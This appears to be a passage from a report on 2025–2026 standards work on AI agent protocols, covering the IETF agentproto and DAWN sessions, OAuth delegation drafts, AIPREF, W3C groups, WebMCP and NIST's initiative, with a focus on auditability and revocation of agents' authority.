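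Supporters still met in Montreal in November 2025, at a side meeting, which anyone can arrange during an IETF week and whose agreements have no formal standing. According to an IETF blog post, they had a strawman charter, a rough text for others to criticize. In January, Raggett (2026) described a proposed charter with three deliverables to a W3C mailing list. One deliverable was a protocol that would let agents work together and exchange a user's text, voice and video. The group expected to start from an existing protocol such as A2A.

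By then there were so many overlapping efforts that Adrian Farrel (not the Stephen Farrell who opposed visibility in TLS) asked for a session to sort them out. Farrel (2026) wrote in *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)* that there had been "numerous side meetings" over the previous few IETF meetings. The session was on 18 March 2026, and its aims, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, were to summarize work at the IETF and elsewhere, including W3C and the Linux Foundation, and to identify what the IETF could take on. It was not meant to form a working group either.

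More BOF requests came in the spring. Mirja Kühlewind submitted the one closest to auditability on 28 May, which the IETF's *BOF Requests* lists as "Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability", or AUDIT. Two months later in Vienna, the agentproto chairs did not include AUDIT in their list of related efforts.

The plan for agentproto had also changed since January. The BoF request, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, described a protocol for long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools, and a general framework for agent communication. In Vienna the proponents put the session layer under MCP and A2A so that either could use it.

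The proposal's presenters worked for Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba. None of these companies was a founding platinum member of the AAIF, though Cisco had a seat on A2A's steering committee. Companies that build networks may well prefer to standardize agents at a layer close to the network, where they have more expertise and more to sell.

### The agentproto polls

The chairs asked eight questions at the end of the session. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) gives these results:

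| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
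| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The answers on scope and on forming a group are hard to reconcile. If the same people, about 210, answered both questions, at least 68 supported forming a group with a charter whose scope they had just called incorrect. Some may have wanted a group first and a better charter later. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, suggested not confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete".

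The result on implementation is more worrying for the proponents, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as to build anything. A protocol with many authors and few implementers would resemble OSI more than TCP/IP. However, the chairs added this question during the session and only 110 people answered it, so some implementers may have missed it.

The chairs called the polls a sense of the room and said they would confirm consensus on the mailing list, as IETF practice requires. The area director, Charles Eckel, promised only a new mailing list and more work on the charter. Hayes (2026) nevertheless reported in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* that the group "was chartered with strong consensus".

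Before the session, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed the group as "Not chartered yet". On 22 October the IETF approved a charter for another group, DAWN, that names AGENTPROTO as a group to coordinate with. This suggests that people expected agentproto's work to continue, but it remains unclear whether the group had a charter by the end of the IETF's next meeting, on 20 November.

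The minutes are also only a draft. Orie Steele, one of the chairs, used Claude Code, an AI tool from Anthropic, to compile them from the human note-takers' notes, the online chat and the slides. According to the minutes, names and affiliations are provisional and need checking against the recording. The minutes are good evidence that someone raised an argument, but weaker evidence of the person's exact wording or how many others agreed.

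### Context across trust boundaries

In the proponents' example, a business traveller asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, then says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The instruction has to reach the hotel's agent, and any agents working for it, without affecting the airline's agent. HTTP does not connect one request to the next. WebSocket, which keeps a connection open in both directions, has no way to close part of an exchange while the rest continues. The proponents wanted a session layer to track the whole job and its parts.

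Ted Hardie thought "session" was the wrong word. Earlier protocols for setting up internet calls connect two endpoints, but here the information about a job has to move with the job across companies and devices, sometimes over a long time. Hardie proposed that the charter describe a way to set up and manage this context as it crosses trust boundaries. This wording might also reassure developers of MCP and A2A that the IETF did not intend to replace their protocols. Jonathan Rosenberg, who co-wrote the framework draft that uses travel as an example, said the framing helped.

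Brian Trammell suggested something even smaller, in which the IETF might standardize an identifier that agents pass along and a few simple rules for passing it. Trammell reasoned that agents are just programs talking to each other, and that what is new is how quickly the connections between them change. Developers already pass trace IDs this way inside a single company's systems, Trammell noted, but the method does not work in open environments. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has a context ID for agents that share an objective. Trammell replied that the IETF could define what such an ID means, and A2A and other protocols could then adopt the definition.

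This modest version could be the most useful part of the proposal for an auditor. Requiring every agent in a chain to keep the original identifier would close the gap that MCP's optional trace ID leaves, provided each company kept a log.

Dick Hardt, who took over as editor of OAuth 2.0 after Hammer resigned, described a newer proposal called AAuth, in which a "mission" provides context for many interactions with the same goal. Hardie answered that a token labelled "related to mission X" is different from one that authorizes an action, and that designers should keep the two separate. An airline could then give the mission label to its payment company for record-keeping without letting the company spend the traveller's money.

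Justin Richer, who wrote the OAuth introspection standard, said that delegation often expands an agent's rights within a limited scope, rather than giving each agent a subset of the previous agent's rights, as people often describe it. For example, an airline's booking agent is allowed to change the seat inventory, which the traveller could never do, but only to fill one seat. An auditor would need to know why the airline gave its agent that extra right as well as what the traveller approved.

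Zaheduzzaman Sarker described context propagation as a matter of traceability and accountability, and said it could hide some information at each boundary. To keep the design manageable, Artur Hecker suggested that the protocol carry a little general information and pointers to blocks of data that it does not interpret. He argued that the IETF would never finish if it tried to define what every kind of job should contain.

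### Whether this belongs in a protocol

Some experienced participants doubted that session and context management belonged in the network. Mark Nottingham asked why building context management into the protocol was better than leaving it to the endpoints. Richard Barnes suspected that this was an application problem and asked for an example of such a session layer working in a more stable setting. Barnes also observed that none of the IETF's best-known protocols, such as DNS, HTTP and SSH, supports pausing and resuming.

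This objection to the more ambitious version is fair, because two programs can manage a paused booking themselves, and a bank and a weather service need different things from a pause. It is less convincing against a shared identifier or a common withdrawal message. If a travel company and a hotel each invent their own message for "this traveller has withdrawn permission", neither company's software will recognize the other's message.

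Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next version of MCP, due five days later, would remove sessions, and asked how the proposed session layer would interact with it. Santosh Pallagatti said that MCP and A2A already handle sessions and context at scale under the Linux Foundation, and asked why their users would rebuild on something from the IETF.

Rosenberg saw MCP's difficulty with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed, since a good design could keep a session without tying an agent to one copy of a server. MCP's maintainers seem to have drawn the opposite conclusion. Dan Druta asked that the charter ease fears of having to "rip and replace" working systems.

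Someone from MCP had proposed a change to the agentproto charter, which Dapeng Liu of Alibaba took as a sign of willingness to work with the IETF. But the chairs made clear in their slides and remarks that an IETF group could refer to MCP and A2A and coordinate with them, but could not direct them.

### Durable owners and sessions that are hard to revoke

Naveed Ihsanullah made the point most relevant to auditability, which the draft charter listed among its motives along with independent revocation. Sessions end and credentials expire, and a log that names an expired credential is of little use to an auditor who cannot find out who was responsible for the agent. Suppose a traveller disputes a charge eight months after a trip. By then the agent's token has expired, the travel company has deleted that copy of the agent, and the company that built it has sold the product to someone else. Even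 with a complete log, the traveller might not be able to find out whom to hold responsible.

The charter expected the OAuth and WIMSE working groups to handle identity. Ihsanullah argued that they produce credentials for running software but do not record a lasting owner, and asked whether the planned gap analysis would list durable ownership as missing and, if not, who was supposed to cover it. The minutes contain no direct answer. Thomas Hardjono asked a related question in the chat about designating who is legally liable for an agent, and said the American Bar Association was interested.

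Pamela Dingle asked the people writing the charter to consider revocation. Dingle said sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available. A company might need to tell six services to stop acting on an agent's authority when the only complete list of those services was in the agent's memory. Login systems that span several companies have had this problem for years. Someone who signs out of the main account may still be signed in to other services.

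Altanai Bisht objected that the charter ruled out "AI agent behavioral security" altogether. Bisht wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that applications could use to detect misuse, but did not expect it to prevent faked voices or images. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco, one of the presenters, said that an agent's permissions, and how systems communicate them, were matters for OAuth. Kathleen Moriarty had already written in the chat that people had found OAuth did not fit, and had pointed to alternative proposals.

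Both safety properties were therefore on the IETF's agenda in Vienna, and knowledgeable people raised them without prompting, but neither had clearly been assigned to a group. If agentproto becomes a working group, its participants could raise them again as objections to a draft, and under rough consensus the group would have to answer those objections.

### DAWN and the discovery of agents

An AI travel agent has to find a hotel's agent before it can deal with it. The IETF created a birds-of-a-feather session (BoF) on this problem, *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (dawn)*, on 11 June 2026 (IETF, 2026). There were already many methods to choose from. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared those under development at the IETF, the AAIF and the mobile phone standards body 3GPP, and in open-source projects. Its criteria included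 the methods' scope, how well they reached across domains, and how well they handled meaning, but it had no separate heading for revocation.

The minutes of the IETF (2026) session on 21 July show a long argument about scope. Some people imagined asking the whole internet for an agent that could translate French into English. Rosenberg called discovery on that scale unsolvable, and Eric Rescorla said it was not plausible. Stephen Farrell doubted that DNS could answer a query such as where to get an MRI scan. At the other extreme, Benjamin Schwartz thought the useful question was roughly "Can anyone here print a PDF?", which existing standards for finding printers may already handle.

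Rescorla worried that the group would solve the easy part and have no plan for anything difficult. Hardie advised finding out what companies already publish and use successfully, and turning that into something interoperable. Jari Arkko suggested limiting the work to finding an agent through a party the searcher already knows and trusts.

Participants also disagreed about trust, most of which the draft excluded. Muhammad Usama Sardar objected that some of the agents people discover on the internet will be malicious. Ihsanullah asked the group to name the identity and accountability properties that discovery depends on, and to settle who would provide them, before starting on a protocol. Éric Vyncke, the area director, insisted on a narrow scope so that the group could succeed. At the end of the session, he was unsure whether it would lead to a charter but was "way more positive" than before.

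The charter then changed quickly. After many speakers asked the group to concentrate on agents, it dropped workloads and other named entities from its title and became "Discovery of Agents With Names". A draft in IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) set December 2027 as the date for sending a finished protocol to the IESG. That schedule would be ambitious compared with those of the RFCs in Huitema's sample.

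On 31 August, Roman Danyliw, an area director, blocked the charter. At the time, the text only required the group to "consider" confidentiality and integrity. Danyliw asked in the IETF ballot, "does that mean they can be ignored?" Danyliw also asked what "between organizations" meant and how it differed from the whole internet.

The charter that the IETF approved on 22 October says that the work "will provide integrity" for all discovery information. It replaces "between organizations" with cooperating parties that have a trust relationship, such as a company and its customers. The ballot and the charter don't prove that Danyliw's objection caused these changes, but each change addresses a specific point in the objection and was made within two months of it. This is close to evidence linking a process feature to a safer protocol, but a charter only specifies what a group should write.

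The same sentence no longer mentions confidentiality. This may be reasonable, since the information is meant to be public, but a search can reveal private information to whoever answers the query, such as when a person looks for an agent that books cancer appointments. The charter does ask for solutions that use existing protocols with support for privacy where possible.

The charter's exclusions matter more for the two safety properties. DAWN will let a travel agent find out where the hotel's agent is, which protocol it uses and what services it offers, but identity management and most evaluation of trust are out of scope, at least at first. Ihsanullah asked for the accountability properties to be named early, but the charter did not make this a requirement.

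### OAuth and WIMSE drafts on identity and delegation

The excluded work is related to that of two existing IETF groups, WIMSE and OAuth. WIMSE, short for Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments, deals with how running software proves its identity to other software. If each of a travel company's 500 agents had its own identity, someone reading a log could tell them apart. In a comment on the DAWN ballot in August, Eckel wrote that WIMSE was adopting a draft on the identity and authorization of AI agents, which "itself points to OAuth for delegation mechanics". Moriarty had mentioned work by Pieter Kasselman and Yaroslav Rosomakho as a possible answer to OAuth's shortcomings, so the two groups' efforts overlap.

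The OAuth group began working on delegation before the current interest in agents. One of its documents describes transaction tokens, short-lived signed statements that services pass along while they handle a request. The tokens record who started the request and in what context, so each service can log the same origin. They work only within one trust domain, such as a single company's systems, so a job that goes from a travel company to a hotel needs an additional mechanism.

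Another OAuth document, on identity chaining, covers the crossing between companies in three steps:

1. The agent asks the travel company's token issuer for a signed grant that is meant for the hotel's issuer and identifies the traveller.
2. The agent presents the grant to the hotel's issuer, which checks the signature and decides whether to trust it.
3. The hotel's issuer gives the agent an access token for the hotel's own services.

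The document advises the hotel's issuer not to provide a refresh token. The agent therefore has to ask the travel company for a new grant when the old one expires, and the company can refuse if the traveller has withdrawn permission.

This limits the damage without either company having to notify the other. Suppose a grant lasts five minutes and the hotel's token lasts ten. An agent that gets a grant just before the withdrawal, and presents it just before it expires, can keep acting for 15 minutes at most. With an ordinary refresh token from the hotel, it might keep acting for weeks. The limit holds only if both issuers follow the advice.

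The IETF already has a way to link credentials, which partly solves the problem of agents A and B, whose tokens came from separate issuers. But it does not provide the lasting record of an owner that Ihsanullah asked for, and the hotel does not have to tell anyone when its copy of the authority ends.

### Preferences and signatures for AI crawlers

The IETF's AI Preferences group, AIPREF, is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. A publisher could put the preference in a web page's headers or in `robots.txt`, the file that websites use to instruct crawlers. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) explains that AIPREF does not try to enforce a preference, authenticate a crawler or determine whether an AI system respected it.

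Publishers and AI developers have disagreed mainly about how to categorize uses of published content. Many publishers want to appear in search results while refusing uses that give readers the content without a visit to the site, such as an AI-written answer above the links. Search companies use AI to rank pages as well as to summarize them, so they find it hard to say where search ends. A publisher who refuses a broad category of AI uses might vanish from search, but a category that covers only training would give publishers no say over AI answers.

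The group originally aimed to finish by August 2025, but in October 2026 Flanagan still described it as working on the problem. The dispute closely resembles the one over Do Not Track. However, a publisher that changes its mind can update its preference for future visits but cannot easily remove an article from a model already trained on it, a problem Do Not Track users did not have.

A separate group, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way for crawlers and agents to authenticate their requests cryptographically, so that a website could detect a program using another's name. This would improve on MCP, where an agent's declared name is unverified. But it would show only which company's software made a request, so an airline would still need other evidence that a traveller had authorized it.

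### W3C's community groups and WebMCP

Most of W3C's work on agent protocols takes place in community groups, which anyone can join for free and which need only five supporters to start. These groups can publish reports, but the reports are not W3C standards and do not have to meet W3C's rules on wide review and implementation experience.

W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group was meeting regularly in late 2025. The index of its mailing list for that November, *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025), lists summaries of meetings on 22 October and 5 November. It also lists a message seeking one more supporter for a new group on the meaning of agents' messages.

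The Semantic Agent Communication Community Group plans to represent identity, delegation, intent and logs in a form that software can interpret. If an airline recorded "the traveller authorized one economy fare under $400" in such a form, a program could compare it with a $1,900 charge. The group's charter is still a draft, though, and the makers of MCP and A2A are not obliged to use the results.

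WebMCP, which engineers at Google and Microsoft developed in W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, has more commercial backing. Despite its name, it is a browser interface, not a version of MCP. An airline's web page can offer functions such as "search flights" or "choose seat", and an agent in the browser can call them without guessing which buttons to press. WebMCP too began as a community group draft, and such a draft is not a standard even if a major browser supports it.

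WebMCP could make audits harder because the agent acts inside a page where the traveller is already logged in. The airline may see the same login cookie whether the traveller or the agent chose the seat, so the page would have to record which of them did. The airline also has not issued the agent a separate token that it could cancel, so withdrawing the agent's authority is mostly up to the browser. If the specification moved to a W3C working group, reviewers could insist that it address both points.

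### NIST's initiative

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity center asked for comments on how organizations should identify agents, delegate authority to them, and log what they do.

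NIST's guidance is generally voluntary, and NIST does not write internet protocols or regulate the companies that do. The guidance can still matter if government agencies or large customers put it into their contracts.

### Who should do the work

Supporters of an IETF group see effort increasingly being wasted. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, described dozens of agent frameworks that each send messages in their own way, and security gaps caused by keys that agents can easily reach. Cullen Jennings of Cisco wanted security well beyond current practice and thought the IETF's rigor on privacy and security was a reason to do the work there. The IETF has improved company protocols before, such as Google's SPDY and QUIC, but Google took part in that work and wanted a standard, while agentproto's main proponents do not control MCP or A2A.

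The case for leaving the work to the AAIF is that it already has the users. Foroughi's point about A2A's context ID suggests that some of what the IETF might design already exists. Grace Rachmany thought that what the proponents called fragmentation could be early experimentation, and was unsure that the IETF was the place to define frameworks. On 4 August, 12 days after the Vienna session, a new Agents working group in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project adopted a charter that calls for prototypes before additions to the protocol. The charter limits the group to how agents behave at the boundaries between systems and leaves sessions to another MCP group. This approach is a sensible way to avoid features nobody uses. It is less reassuring to anyone concerned about revocation, because MCP has so far left revocation out and outsiders have no way to appeal.

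Stephen Farrell argued for waiting, because the authorization information that agents would have to pass around is very complicated and nobody had shown that agents could handle it safely. He suggested that the IETF drop the framework, let others produce a proof of concept, and then decide which gaps it should fill. Jennings favoured a group but agreed that some uses might not yet be solvable with reasonable security. At the DAWN session, Sardar had similarly suggested starting with a research group to identify specific engineering problems.

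Waiting would protect the IETF from standardizing a bad design, which it arguably did with parts of OAuth 2.0. But the companies with the most users are the most likely to build the proof of concept, and by the time it works, their choices about logs and tokens may be hard to change. Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it picked the wrong framework, which is a reasonable concern about standardizing early.

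Three companies could run a small proof of concept by connecting their agents in a chain, withdrawing the first agent's authority and measuring how long the last agent kept working. Steven Mih told the DAWN session that implementers had already tested one part of auditing, verifiable records of agents' actions, at the IETF's hackathon the weekend before.
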